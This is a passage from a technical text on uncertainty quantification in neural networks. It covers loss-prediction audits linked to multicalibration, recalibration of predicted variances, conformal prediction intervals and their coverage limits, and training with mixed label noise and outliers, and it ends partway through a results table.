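Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out the theory of this audit for yes/no prediction. Their first model outputs p(x), the probability that the label y is 1 rather than 0, and its squared loss is ℓ = (y − p)². If p is correct, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

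$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is the first model's own estimate of its loss, and it needs no extra training. It plays the part that σ² plays in regression. The advantage of a second model g is the amount by which it reduces the squared error of the loss estimate:

$$\mathrm{adv}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - p(1-p))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - g)^2\big]$$

What an advantage reveals depends on what information the second model has.

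| Access | What the second model receives | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | p(x) | p is miscalibrated |
| Input | p(x) and the input | p is miscalibrated within some group of inputs |
| Representation | p(x), the input and further features | p is miscalibrated within some group that these features define |

The extra features can be internal, such as the first model's last hidden layer, or external, such as another model's features or an expert's notes. A large enough second model could compute the internal features from the input, but it could not compute external features that contain information the input lacks.

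### Why an advantage implies a calibration failure

A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within many groups at once, including overlapping groups. Formally, the average of (y − p)·c must be close to zero for every weight function c in a chosen collection, where y is the outcome, p is the prediction, and c takes values between −1 and 1. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the average prediction in the group must be close to the average outcome there. The weights can also depend on p, so the definition includes ordinary calibration.

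The link to loss prediction comes from an identity that holds because y is always 0 or 1:

$$\ell - p(1-p) = (1-2p)(y-p)$$

The left side is the error in the first model's estimate of its own loss, and the right side is the error in its prediction times a known factor. Let δ = g − p(1 − p) be the difference between the two loss estimates. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathrm{adv}(g) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(1-2p)(y-p)\big] - \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

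If the advantage is α, the first expectation is at least α/2, so p violates multicalibration by at least α/2 for the weight function c = δ(1 − 2p).

The converse also holds. If some δ with values between −1 and 1 makes that expectation equal to β > 0, adding βδ to the first model's estimate gives an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β². For a family of second models, let A be the largest advantage that any of them achieves, and M the largest multicalibration failure over the weight functions they generate. Then

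$$\tfrac{1}{2}A \le M \le \sqrt{A'}$$

where A′ is the largest advantage once the family also includes mixtures with the first model's own estimate. So finding a useful loss predictor is about as hard as finding a group in which p is miscalibrated. The result is relative to the family, and a second model that is too simple can miss a large failure.

### A small example

Suppose a network predicts whether a metal part will pass inspection, and it outputs p = 0.8 for every part. Half of the parts come from factory A, where 90% pass, and half from factory B, where 70% pass.

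| | Factory A | Factory B | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of passing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Actual share that passes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The network's own estimate of its loss | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual average loss | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The network is perfectly calibrated overall, and its estimate of its average loss is exactly right. A second model that receives only p can do no better than predict a loss of 0.16. If it also receives the factory, it can predict 0.10 for A and 0.22 for B, which gives it an advantage of 0.06² = 0.0036. The weight c is then 0.036 for factory A and −0.036 for factory B, and the average of (y − p)·c is 0.0036, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.0018.

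The difference between the factories also shows how to improve the prediction. Changing p to 0.9 for factory A and 0.7 for factory B lowers the average loss from 0.16 to 0.15. In general, anyone who finds such a weight function can use it to correct p and reduce the squared loss, as Gollakota and colleagues recall from earlier work on multicalibration.

The advantage is only about 6% of the variance of the loss, because a single label gives little information about a probability. It takes about 240 test parts for the advantage to reach two standard errors, in addition to the data needed to train the second model.

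### The blind spot at one half

When p = 1/2, the squared loss is 1/4 whichever label occurs, so the first model's estimate of its loss is right even if p is badly wrong. If every part from factory A passed, every part from factory B failed, and the network output 0.5 throughout, the audit would show no error in the loss estimates.

The factor 1 − 2p in the equations is zero at p = 1/2, so the audit is weak near that point. The factor's size is only 0.1 at p = 0.45, compared with 0.6 at p = 0.8. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also makes the audit weak near p = 1/2. Gollakota and colleagues suggest running the audit with several losses that weaken it at different values of p. One could also train the second model to predict the signed error y − p, which removes the factor.

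### The evidence from experiments

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public datasets, one about credit default and one about a bank's marketing. They trained six kinds of first model and four kinds of second model, and gave the second models both the input and p. They measured multicalibration as the largest calibration error among predefined groups based on features such as occupation and education, with 13 groups for one dataset and 15 for the other.

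All four kinds of second model had a larger advantage when the first model's worst-group error was larger. For the three poorly calibrated kinds of first model (decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes), the advantage was also larger in groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible even within groups. These results agree with the theory but don't test its bounds, because the researchers chose the groups beforehand and the theorem concerns weight functions that the second models generate.

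### Networks with a separate error output

Some networks have one output for the prediction and another, trained alongside it, for the expected loss. For a classifier, the theorem implies that at the end of training the second output either adds little to the estimate p(1 − p), which needs only the predicted probability p, or adds a lot, in which case the prediction itself could be improved. A team that finds it adds a lot should therefore try to correct the prediction before relying on the second output to flag mistakes.

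Gollakota and colleagues still see possible uses for error outputs. Training one may help the network find regions that it predicts badly, even if the output has little advantage by the end of training. Some tasks also provide no other estimate of the loss. In image segmentation, for example, the network outlines objects, and a separate output predicts how well each outline overlaps the true object.

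The exception is a second model that has information the first one lacked. A hospital might use a network trained only on X-rays from other hospitals, but also have doctors' observations and patients' histories. A second model that uses these records can predict the network's loss better than the network's own estimate does, even if nobody could improve the network using X-rays alone. Features from a large pretrained model could also help. The hospital could also use the extra information to improve the diagnosis.

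### Does an advantage mean a poor ranking?

Rabanser and Papernot apply the theorem to classifiers that can decline to answer. They state that the ranking error (the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong inputs to answer) is at most √(2A), where A is the largest advantage of any second model in a family.

Their proof has gaps. If the classifier answers a fraction c of the inputs, the argument produces a factor of 1/c and then drops it, although this factor can be large (10 when c is 0.1). The proof also assumes that the family generates the weight function that marks the wrongly accepted inputs, which a simple family may not do.

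A large advantage can come from errors in the scale of the predicted uncertainty alone, although they also describe it as a certificate of poor ranking. Suppose a classifier has 99% confidence on half of the inputs and is right on 90% of them, and has 90% confidence on the other half and is right on 60%. It ranks the two halves correctly, but a second model that predicts error rates of 10% and 40%, instead of the classifier's 1% and 10%, has an advantage of 0.049.

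Their experiments are more informative. They trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data from three datasets and used the other 20% to train a small network that predicted mistakes from the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of image), the small network's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds), it grew considerably for ordinary classifiers, with or without rescaled confidences, but stayed near its starting value for an ensemble and for a method that relabels uncertain examples during training. On a dataset of car models, it grew this way for every method except the ensemble.

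Rabanser and Papernot plotted how much the advantage had changed since the first pass through the data. A flat curve therefore means that a second model's advantage stayed the same after that pass, but the model could still have had an advantage throughout.

### What carries over to a predicted σ

Gollakota and colleagues prove their theorem for yes/no labels and say that many of the results extend to several classes. Part of the argument also works for regression. Let e be the error y − μ, let g be a second model's prediction of e², and let δ = g − σ². Then

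$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e^2-\sigma^2)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(e^2-g)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(e^2-\sigma^2)\big] - \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

A positive advantage means that the squared errors differ from σ² on inputs that δ picks out. Conversely, if the average of δ(e² − σ²) is β > 0, then δ can be scaled to give an advantage of β²/E[δ²].

In the invented case, where 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, the second model's advantage depends on what it receives. The table gives the advantage of an ideal second model that receives only σ, and of one that also receives the input and can recognise the hard ones.

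| Estimate | Advantage with σ only | Advantage with σ and the input | Extra from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| True σ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant σ of 1.34 | 0 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| True σ halved | 5.06 | 5.06 | 0 |
| True σ shuffled | 5.76 | 11.52 | 5.76 |

The audit with access to the input detects the constant σ, even though its mean z² was 1 and its binned error was 0%. The last column distinguishes ranking faults from calibration faults. Rescaling fixes the halved σ completely, so the input adds nothing. For the constant and shuffled σ, no function of σ can separate the easy inputs from the hard ones, and only the input helps. There is also a ranking fault if the best correction based on σ alone reverses the order of some values.

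For yes/no labels, an advantage always means that the prediction is wrong, because the error in the loss estimate always contains the factor y − p. In regression, an advantage over σ² can come from either noise or the network's own error, because the expected squared error includes both. For the constant σ, the advantage is large, at 5.76, even though the errors average zero at every input, so no correction to μ would help.

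Lahlou and colleagues separate the two parts by subtracting an estimate of the noise variance from the second model's predicted loss. The remainder estimates the model uncertainty, including systematic mistakes that every member of an ensemble might share. The noise estimate can come from repeated measurements at the same input, or be zero for a noiseless simulation. When neither is available, a practical check is to train another model to predict the signed error y − μ. If its predictions on new data are more accurate than always predicting zero, μ can be improved.

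*Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) defines multicalibration for a predicted variance that is meant to describe the target's own spread. Comparing predicted and observed variances over a whole group doesn't work. If the target is always 0 for half of a group's inputs and always 1 for the other half, its true variance is 0 at every input but 1/4 over the group. The paper therefore compares only inputs in the same group that have the same predicted mean and the same predicted variance. Changing either prediction changes which inputs are compared, so the two have to be corrected together. The algorithm alternates between them and provably converges in a small number of rounds.

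Jung and colleagues do not connect this definition to loss prediction. A full counterpart of the classification theorem would need to show when an advantage over σ² implies that μ can be improved. It would also need to handle heavy-tailed errors. The advantage depends only on squared errors, but the variance of its estimate on a finite test set depends on the fourth power of the errors, so a few extreme cases can determine the result.

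If a second model predicts errors better than σ, it can also replace σ. *LOCUS* (2026) fits a model of the loss on held-out data, then uses more held-out data to convert its output into an upper bound on each prediction's loss. The bound's guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so the loss can still exceed the bound too often within a group.

### Auditing the intervals instead

Turning σ into intervals makes the audit a yes/no problem again, so each extreme error counts as a single miss. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, audit intervals produced by any method. For intervals meant to cover 90% of the true values, they set z = 1 if the true value lies inside and 0 if it doesn't. They then train a classifier h to predict z from the input. If coverage is 90% for every kind of input, no classifier can beat a constant prediction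 of 0.9. If a classifier reliably beats it, coverage must be wrong for some inputs.

They recommend measuring the result with

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{sign}\big(h(x_i)-0.9\big)\,(z_i-0.9)$$

where m is the number of test inputs. D estimates the average absolute gap between actual coverage and 90%. In their procedure, five classifiers each train on four fifths of the test data and score the remaining fifth, so no input is scored by a classifier that trained on it.

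In one test, the spread of the target depended on one of eight input variables, and all the intervals had the same width. With 1,500 test points, D was 9.1 percentage points, close to the true value of 9.8. For intervals with the correct width at every input, D was −0.5, about zero. The more common method, which clusters the inputs and averages the coverage gap over the clusters, gave 1.6 points for the equal-width intervals and 1.4 for the correct ones, too close to distinguish the two cases.

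The size of the gap found depends on the classifier. On eight regression datasets, LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered on average 69% of the largest gap that any method found, compared with 34% for clustering. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default. On average, D does not exceed the true gap, so a clearly positive value is good evidence of a fault. A value near zero could mean that there is no fault, or that the classifier was too weak or had too little data to find one.

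D can be split into one part from excessive coverage and another from insufficient coverage. For the constant σ in the invented case, the 90% intervals cover 93% of all true values, but the average coverage gap with an ideal classifier would be about 10 points. Intervals that are too wide for the easy inputs contribute 6.5 points, and intervals that are too narrow for the hard ones contribute 3.6.

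## Rescaling the estimate on held-out data

When a network's σ values are too large or too small, held-out data can often be used to correct them without further training of the network. The correction can be anything from a single fitted number to a small additional network. Checking the result requires a separate held-out set.

### One factor for every σ

The simplest repair multiplies every σ by the same number s. Levi and colleagues proposed choosing the s that minimises the NLL on held-out data, and Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, gave the solution in closed form. With μ and σ fixed, the average NLL over n held-out examples is

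$$L(s) = \log s + \frac{\langle z^2\rangle}{2s^2} + \text{constant}$$

Its derivative, 1/s − ⟨z²⟩/s³, is zero when

$$s = \sqrt{\langle z^2\rangle} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

The best factor is the root mean square of the z-scores. In the invented case, the halved σ has a mean z² of 4, so its factor is 2, which restores the true σ. The constant σ has a factor of 1, which leaves it unchanged. The shuffled σ has a factor of 1.28, which brings its mean z² to 1 but still leaves a binned error of 11%, down from 36%. Its NLL is then 0.86, still worse than the constant σ's 0.79.

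Estimating the single scaling factor s takes few examples. If the z-scores are Gaussian, the relative standard error of s is about 1/√(2n), or 7% with 100 examples and 2% with 1,000. Extreme errors are a bigger problem than small samples. In Pernot's dataset on the elastic properties of materials, five errors raised the mean z² to about 820, so rescaling would multiply every σ by 29.

Levi and colleagues fitted the factor for their object detector on about 6,000 images of road scenes and obtained values between 1.1 and 1.2 for the four box coordinates. On other images, rescaling reduced the binned error from 25.4% to 4.7% for the vertical position and from 24.4% to 8.4% for the width.

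Laves and colleagues worked on medical imaging tasks such as estimating a child's age from a scan of the hand. They trained until the predictions stopped improving and then rescaled σ by a single factor, because stopping earlier made the predictions less accurate. When they replaced the factor with a small neural network, it tended to overfit the held-out data and was less well calibrated.

The scaling factor made a very large difference to Jordahn and colleagues' networks where σ had collapsed, but a much smaller one on California house values, where σ had not collapsed.

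### Correcting the stated probabilities

One factor stretches or shrinks the predicted Gaussian but cannot change its shape. Kuleshov and colleagues instead correct the probabilities that the network states:

1. For each held-out example, compute F_x(y), the probability that the network placed below the true value.
2. For each level p, find the share of held-out examples for which this probability is at most p.
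3. Fit a function R from the stated level to the observed share. Isotonic regression does this with the best-fitting staircase that never goes down.
4. For new inputs, replace F_x with R(F_x).

With the halved σ, only 79% of the true values fall below the predicted 95th percentile, so the correction relabels that percentile as the 79th. The real 95th percentile is the network's predicted 99.95th.

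The probability correction can also fix the shape of the predicted distribution. With a constant σ of 1.34, 77% of true values fall within one σ, and rescaling doesn't change this because the factor is 1. The correction shrinks the 68% interval from ±1.34 to about ±1.1, which covers 68% of true values.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples. It lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017, and the error of Bayesian linear regression on six. Their guarantee of calibration holds only with enough independent data from the same source.

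Isotonic regression can also correct σ directly, by fitting a non-decreasing function from the predicted variance to the squared error. Jordahn and colleagues compared this with the single factor and found no general benefit. It helped the ordinary NLL network on California house values, where the test NLL fell from 0.546 to 0.415. On the face photographs, with 2,410 held-out examples, it was worse for all four training methods, and the β-NLL network's test NLL rose from 3.32 to 6.57. A likely cause is that some steps of the fitted function average only a few squared errors. If a step is too low by chance, new inputs on that step get a σ that is far too small.

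Their results for the faithful method show what isotonic regression does when σ ranks the inputs badly. The table gives the test NLL on the four closely related molecular energies.

| Energy | Faithful, one factor | Faithful, isotonic | Separate network with one σ for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.32 | −2.85 | −2.85 |
| Internal energy at room temperature | −2.60 | −2.82 | −2.84 |
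| Enthalpy | −1.92 | −2.85 | −2.85 |
| Free energy | −1.48 | −2.75 | −2.74 |

Isotonic regression improved the scores to almost exactly those of a network with no per-input σ. The faithful networks tended to have larger errors where σ was smaller, so the best non-decreasing function of σ was probably close to flat. The correction improved the NLL by removing the differences in σ between inputs.

### Conformal intervals

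Conformal prediction gives intervals a coverage guarantee without assuming any shape for the errors. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows when σ is available:

1. Fix μ and σ, then take n held-out examples that had no influence on either.
2. Compute the score |y − μ|/σ for each.
3. To cover a share 1 − α of true values, sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this score q. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
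4. For a new input x, use the interval μ(x) ± q·σ(x).

The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, but a new kind of input breaks it, and coverage can then fall. Several photographs of one patient are also not exchangeable with a photograph of a new patient. Under exchangeability,

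$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(|Y-\mu(X)| \le q\,\sigma(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof is short. The new example's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The interval contains the true value if the score is in one of the first k places, which has probability k/(n + 1).

For 90% coverage with 100 held-out examples, k = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91, and the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. A finite interval requires at least 9 held-out examples at the 90% level, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

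The probability in the guarantee also averages over possible held-out sets, and a user has only one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, bounds the loss from an unlucky set. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 examples, this means nominal 90% intervals have at least 86.6% coverage for at least nine in ten held-out sets. The bound is loose. Coverage typically varies by about 1 percentage point between sets of 1,000 and by 3 points between sets of 100.

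Jordahn and colleagues' experiments show the difference between a single factor and a conformal quantile. The table gives the coverage of intervals from ordinary mean-variance networks, averaged over 13 tasks.

| Intended coverage | One factor, Gaussian intervals | Conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.3% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

After rescaling, the Gaussian intervals were too wide at the lower levels and too narrow at 99%, which suggests that the z-scores had heavy tails. The conformal method uses a separate quantile for each level, so its coverage came within half a percentage point of every target. It is also much less sensitive to a few extreme errors. The five errors that would multiply σ by 29 make up less than 0.1% of that dataset, so they would hardly move the 90% quantile.

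### Coverage on average and coverage for each group

The guarantee holds on average over all inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the likely range by which a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

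The invented case shows the same effect. The table gives the conformal 90% intervals for each of the four estimates, assuming a very large held-out set.

| Estimate | Multiplier q | Overall coverage | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True σ | 1.64 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.95 |
| Constant σ of 1.34 | 1.44 | 90% | 95% | 48% | 3.86 |
| True σ halved | 3.29 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.95 |
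| True σ shuffled | 1.86 | 90% | 94% | 51% | 4.46 |

The constant σ gives an interval of ±1.93 for every input. These intervals miss the true values of more than half of the hard inputs, yet the conformal guarantee holds. They are also the narrowest on average, so someone comparing the estimates by overall coverage and average width would choose the constant σ over the true σ.

Jordahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. At the 90% level, conformal intervals that used the network's σ were on average 1.11 times as wide as constant-width ones, but their median width was 0.86 times that of the constant-width ones, so most inputs got narrower intervals and a minority got much wider ones. Measuring coverage within groups shows whether the wider intervals went to the inputs that were harder to predict.

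If the groups are known beforehand, the fix is to compute a separate quantile for each. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. A single quantile gave average error rates of 3.6% for ordinary email and 9.1% for spam, while separate quantiles brought both close to 5%. In regression, the groups have to depend on the input, because the target is unknown when the interval is needed. In the invented example, separate quantiles for easy and hard inputs would give 90% coverage in both groups, even with the constant σ. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 held-out examples in a typical group.

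### Why exact coverage for each input is impossible

Even with finer and finer groups, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every single input across all possible data sources, unless its intervals are useless. Vovk proves this, and Barber and colleagues restate and extend the result.

The argument uses a very small region of inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled examples and the region contains one input in a million, so there is a 99.9% chance that none of the examples lie in it. Suppose also that some method gives the inputs there intervals at most 10 units long.

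If the data source changes only inside the region, so that the targets there spread evenly over 10,000 units, the 1,000 examples will almost always look exactly as before. The method will then produce the same short intervals, which will miss about 99.9% of the region's targets. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input for every source must avoid this failure however far the targets spread, so at almost every input it has to give an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time.

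The argument fails for inputs that occur repeatedly, such as a few fixed categories, because the data then show how the target varies at each one. It also fails under some assumptions. For example, if the distribution of the target changes smoothly with the input, some methods achieve coverage at each input that approaches the intended level as the amount of data grows.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of the inputs. Intervals with 99.5% overall coverage achieve it, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. They prove that no method that meets this goal can give meaningfully narrower intervals on average. In the invented case, 90% coverage in every such group requires 99% overall coverage. With the constant σ, this means ±4.93 for every input, which is right for the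 hard inputs and three times too wide for the easy ones.

The goal becomes achievable when the groups come from a limited collection chosen beforehand. Barber and colleagues' method gives each input the widest interval required by any group it belongs to. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* also lists a more flexible condition, in which coverage errors must average to zero when weighted by a function of the input, similar to the weight functions in multicalibration.

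### What a common rescaling cannot repair

Multiplying σ by a single factor, correcting the stated probabilities and using a conformal quantile all produce intervals whose width is σ times a number common to all inputs, so ranking the inputs by interval width gives the same order as ranking them by σ. Isotonic regression on σ can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two inputs. None of these corrections can therefore make a poor σ better at finding large errors.

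For the same reason, good coverage after a conformal step is no evidence that σ is informative. The shuffled σ has exactly 90% coverage, and its intervals are wider on average than those of a constant σ. Levi and colleagues construct an example in which an uninformative width gives perfect coverage without any correction. The targets are standard Gaussian draws. For each target, the network predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails) whose width is the absolute value of another, independent Gaussian draw. The ratio of two such draws has exactly a Cauchy distribution, so coverage is perfect at every level even though the width is random.

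Anyone given a conformal interval should check how well the underlying σ ranks the errors, and whether intervals built from σ do better than constant-width ones within groups of inputs.

### Multipliers that depend on the input

To improve the ranking, a correction has to use more than σ. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, replace the common multiplier with a function q(x). Their networks predict the force on each atom in a material, and the starting σ comes from an existing estimate for a network that is already trained. A small additional network reads the first network's internal description of an atom's surroundings and outputs q(x). Training on held-out data minimises

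$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|\,q(x_i)\,\sigma(x_i) - |\text{error}_i|\,\big|$$

where the weights w_i are typically larger for larger errors. They compared this with one conformal multiplier for all atoms and with a separate multiplier for each of several classes of similar surroundings. On lithium chloride, using 10% of the atomic configurations for the correction, the rank correlation between σ and the error was:

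| Correction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.386 |
| One multiplier | 0.386 |
| One multiplier per class | 0.420 |
| Multiplier from a small network | 0.589 |

The extra step took only 0.02% of the total computing time. When Ho and colleagues varied the amount of held-out data, the results stopped improving after about 25 configurations, although each configuration contains many atoms and so provides many errors.

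Ho and colleagues also checked whether the corrected σ could find the worst prediction in a stretch of a molecular simulation. They fitted the correction on the first 75% of the simulation and tested it on the rest, where they compared predictions with a reference calculation every 4 picoseconds. In stretches of 12 picoseconds, the original σ identified the configuration with the largest error 30% of the time, and the corrected σ did so 70% of the time. Each stretch contains about three configurations, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. These percentages could come from as few as ten stretches, with three successes for the original σ and seven for the corrected one, so this test is much weaker evidence than the rank correlations.

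This training objective improves the ranking but doesn't guarantee coverage, and its output isn't a standard deviation. With equal weights, the best value of q(x)σ(x) is the median absolute error at x, which is 0.67 times the standard deviation for Gaussian errors. Weights that favour large errors raise this value by an unknown amount. Rescaling the output by a single factor fitted on fresh held-out data would make it usable as an error bar. A conformal step on fresh data, with |error|/(q(x)σ(x)) as the score, would restore the guarantee of average coverage while keeping the better ranking.

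## Training data that mixes noise levels

Real datasets often combine labels of different quality. A table of solubilities may contain careful measurements, quick ones and a few typing errors, along with molecules that are hard to predict. The variance output is trained on the errors for all these examples in the same way, and its best value at each input is the expected squared error there. The usefulness of σ depends on where the errors come from and whether their source can be inferred from the input.

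| Origin of the errors | Effect on σ | Ranking of errors on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that depends on visible features | σ follows the noise from input to input | Good |
| Noise from a source that the input does not reveal | σ settles at one average for all sources | None |
| A few gross outliers | σ rises far above the usual error | None, if the outliers fall at random |
| Exact labels that are hard to fit | σ follows the network's own errors, and shrinks as the network fits the training data | Often good, even when σ is much too small |

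### Noise that the input reveals

Suppose half of the labels come from a precise instrument and have a spread of 1, the other half come from an imprecise one and have a spread of 3, and an input feature records which instrument was used. The best σ is then 1 for the precise instrument and 3 for the other. This σ is calibrated for both, and its rank correlation with the absolute error is 0.51, the value given earlier for a perfect σ when half the inputs are hard. When training adjusts the mean, each precise label gets nine times the weight of an imprecise one, which is the ideal weighting here.

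Even in this favourable case, σ follows the expected error, not data quality. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty could pick out corrupted parts of satellite images. Their networks assign a crop type to every pixel, so the uncertainty came from the predicted class probabilities instead of a σ. They added random noise to whole fields in images of French farmland, which corrupted 17.5% of the pixels on average.

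The networks flagged the noisy pixels well only when the noise in the test images was much stronger than the noise in the training images. When the two were equal, the uncertainty on noisy pixels was close to that on clean ones. Much of the lower uncertainty was justified, because the network had learned to predict well despite the noise. With mild noise in the test images only, a standard network's overlap score fell from 64.8 to 59.8, but it was 64.3 when the training images had the same noise. The uncertainty would still be little help in finding a faulty sensor if the same fault was common in the training data.

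### Noise from a hidden source

Now remove the instrument from the inputs, and suppose that nothing else in them is related to it. At every input, a label is equally likely to have variance 1 or variance 9, so the best variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3^2 = 5, \qquad \sigma \approx 2.24$$

The same σ applies to every input, so it ranks nothing. The table shows how it fits the labels from each instrument.

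| | Precise instrument | Imprecise instrument | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True spread | 1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| Predicted σ | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Mean z² | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Coverage of 68% intervals | 97% | 54% | 76% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 100% | 78% | 89% |

No function of the input could predict the variance better, so an audit with a second model that receives only the input would not detect a problem. If the second model also received the name of the instrument, it could predict variances of 1 and 9 instead of 5, an advantage of 16 in mean squared error.

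The hidden source also makes the prediction less accurate. Averaging n labels for similar inputs with equal weights gives a variance of 5/n, while weighting each label by the inverse of its true variance gives 1.8/n. Without knowledge of the source, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels to reach the same precision.

The input often partly indicates which instrument produced the label. Suppose the imprecise instrument measured 80% of the large molecules and 20% of the small ones. The best σ is then 2.72 for large molecules and 1.61 for small ones, and the difference comes only from how the measurements were divided between the instruments. If all future measurements come from the precise instrument, the true spread is 1 for both groups, so σ is too large for both and wrongly ranks large molecules as harder to predict. Held-out labels with the same mixture would not reveal this, so a check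 needs labels of the same quality as those expected in use.

The obvious remedy is to record each label's source and use it in training. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) does this for satellite images, combining a small reliable dataset with larger ones from inaccurate or outdated sources. Attaching the source to each label lets the training procedure weight the sources differently. Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, learn each source's bias and reliability from the readings of several sensors, without any true values. Their model lets reliability depend on measurement conditions. On air-quality data, the model was more accurate than a simple average of the sensors.

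A user may care about the quantity itself rather than its noisy label. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) notes that the trained variance is the sum of the quantity's own variance and the variance of the label noise. It estimates the label noise variance by averaging the lowest 1% of the predicted variances on the training set. This works if some inputs determine the quantity almost exactly and the label noise is the same for all inputs. If the network's variances have collapsed on its training data, the estimate will be much too low.

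### A few gross outliers

Suppose the spread is 1 everywhere, but 1% of the labels are off by 30, some too high and some too low, because someone misplaced a decimal point. If these mistakes fall at random, the best variance is

$$\sigma^2 = 1 + 0.01\times 30^2 = 10, \qquad \sigma\approx 3.2$$

The 1% of labels that are bad make σ more than three times too large for the other 99%. The mean z² is still 1, because z² averages 0.1 for the good labels and about 90 for the bad ones. The 68% intervals cover almost 99% of all labels. A very flexible network could instead raise σ only around the individual outliers in its training set, or fit them exactly and make wrong predictions nearby.

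Outliers also distort the prediction. For a given σ, the Gaussian loss pulls the mean towards a label in proportion to the error, so a label that is off by 30 pulls 30 times as hard as one that is off by 1. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using $\beta$-divergences* (2026) proves more generally that even a tiny share of bad labels can break ordinary likelihood training if those labels are far enough off. It proposes a different loss with a setting β that limits their influence. This β is unrelated to the one in the β-NLL.

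### Outputs with heavier tails

Another remedy is to replace the Gaussian with a distribution that makes large errors less surprising. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, uses a Student's t distribution. The network has three outputs: the prediction μ, a scale s and the degrees of freedom ν. The loss for one label is

$$L = \log s + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right) + c(\nu)$$

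where c(ν) depends only on ν. For large ν, this becomes the Gaussian NLL. For small ν, the loss grows only with the logarithm of a large error and not with its square. The gradient on the mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{(\nu+1)(\mu-y)}{\nu s^2+(y-\mu)^2}$$

With s = 1 and ν = 5, the Student-t loss gives gradients of size 1, 1.3 and 0.2 for errors of 1, 3 and 30, while the Gaussian loss gives 1, 3 and 30. In the example with 1% outliers, with ν fixed at 5, the best scale is 0.86 without the outliers and 0.89 with them. With the outliers included, the Student-t's 95% interval is ±2.3 and covers about 97% of the labels, while the Gaussian's is ±6.2 and covers about 99%.

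Because large errors have only a weak influence on training, the network is slow to correct a prediction that is far from a correct label, much as it would be if the label were an outlier.

The output s is also easy to mistake for the standard deviation, which is s√(ν/(ν − 2)). That is about 1.15 in this example, and it is infinite if ν is 2 or less, which Pourkamali-Anaraki's network allows. Even the correct conversion gives a mean z² of about 7.6 on labels that include the outliers, because the outliers have little influence on the fitted distribution. Coverage is a fairer test of such a network than the mean z².

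Pourkamali-Anaraki tested the method on artificial data that combine outliers with noise that grows with the input. The target was 2 + 3x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5x, for x between 0 and 5. A random 10% of the 1,000 training points received extra noise three times as large. Each network had one hidden layer of 16 units and a target coverage of 90% on 100 test points from the same source.

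| Method | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
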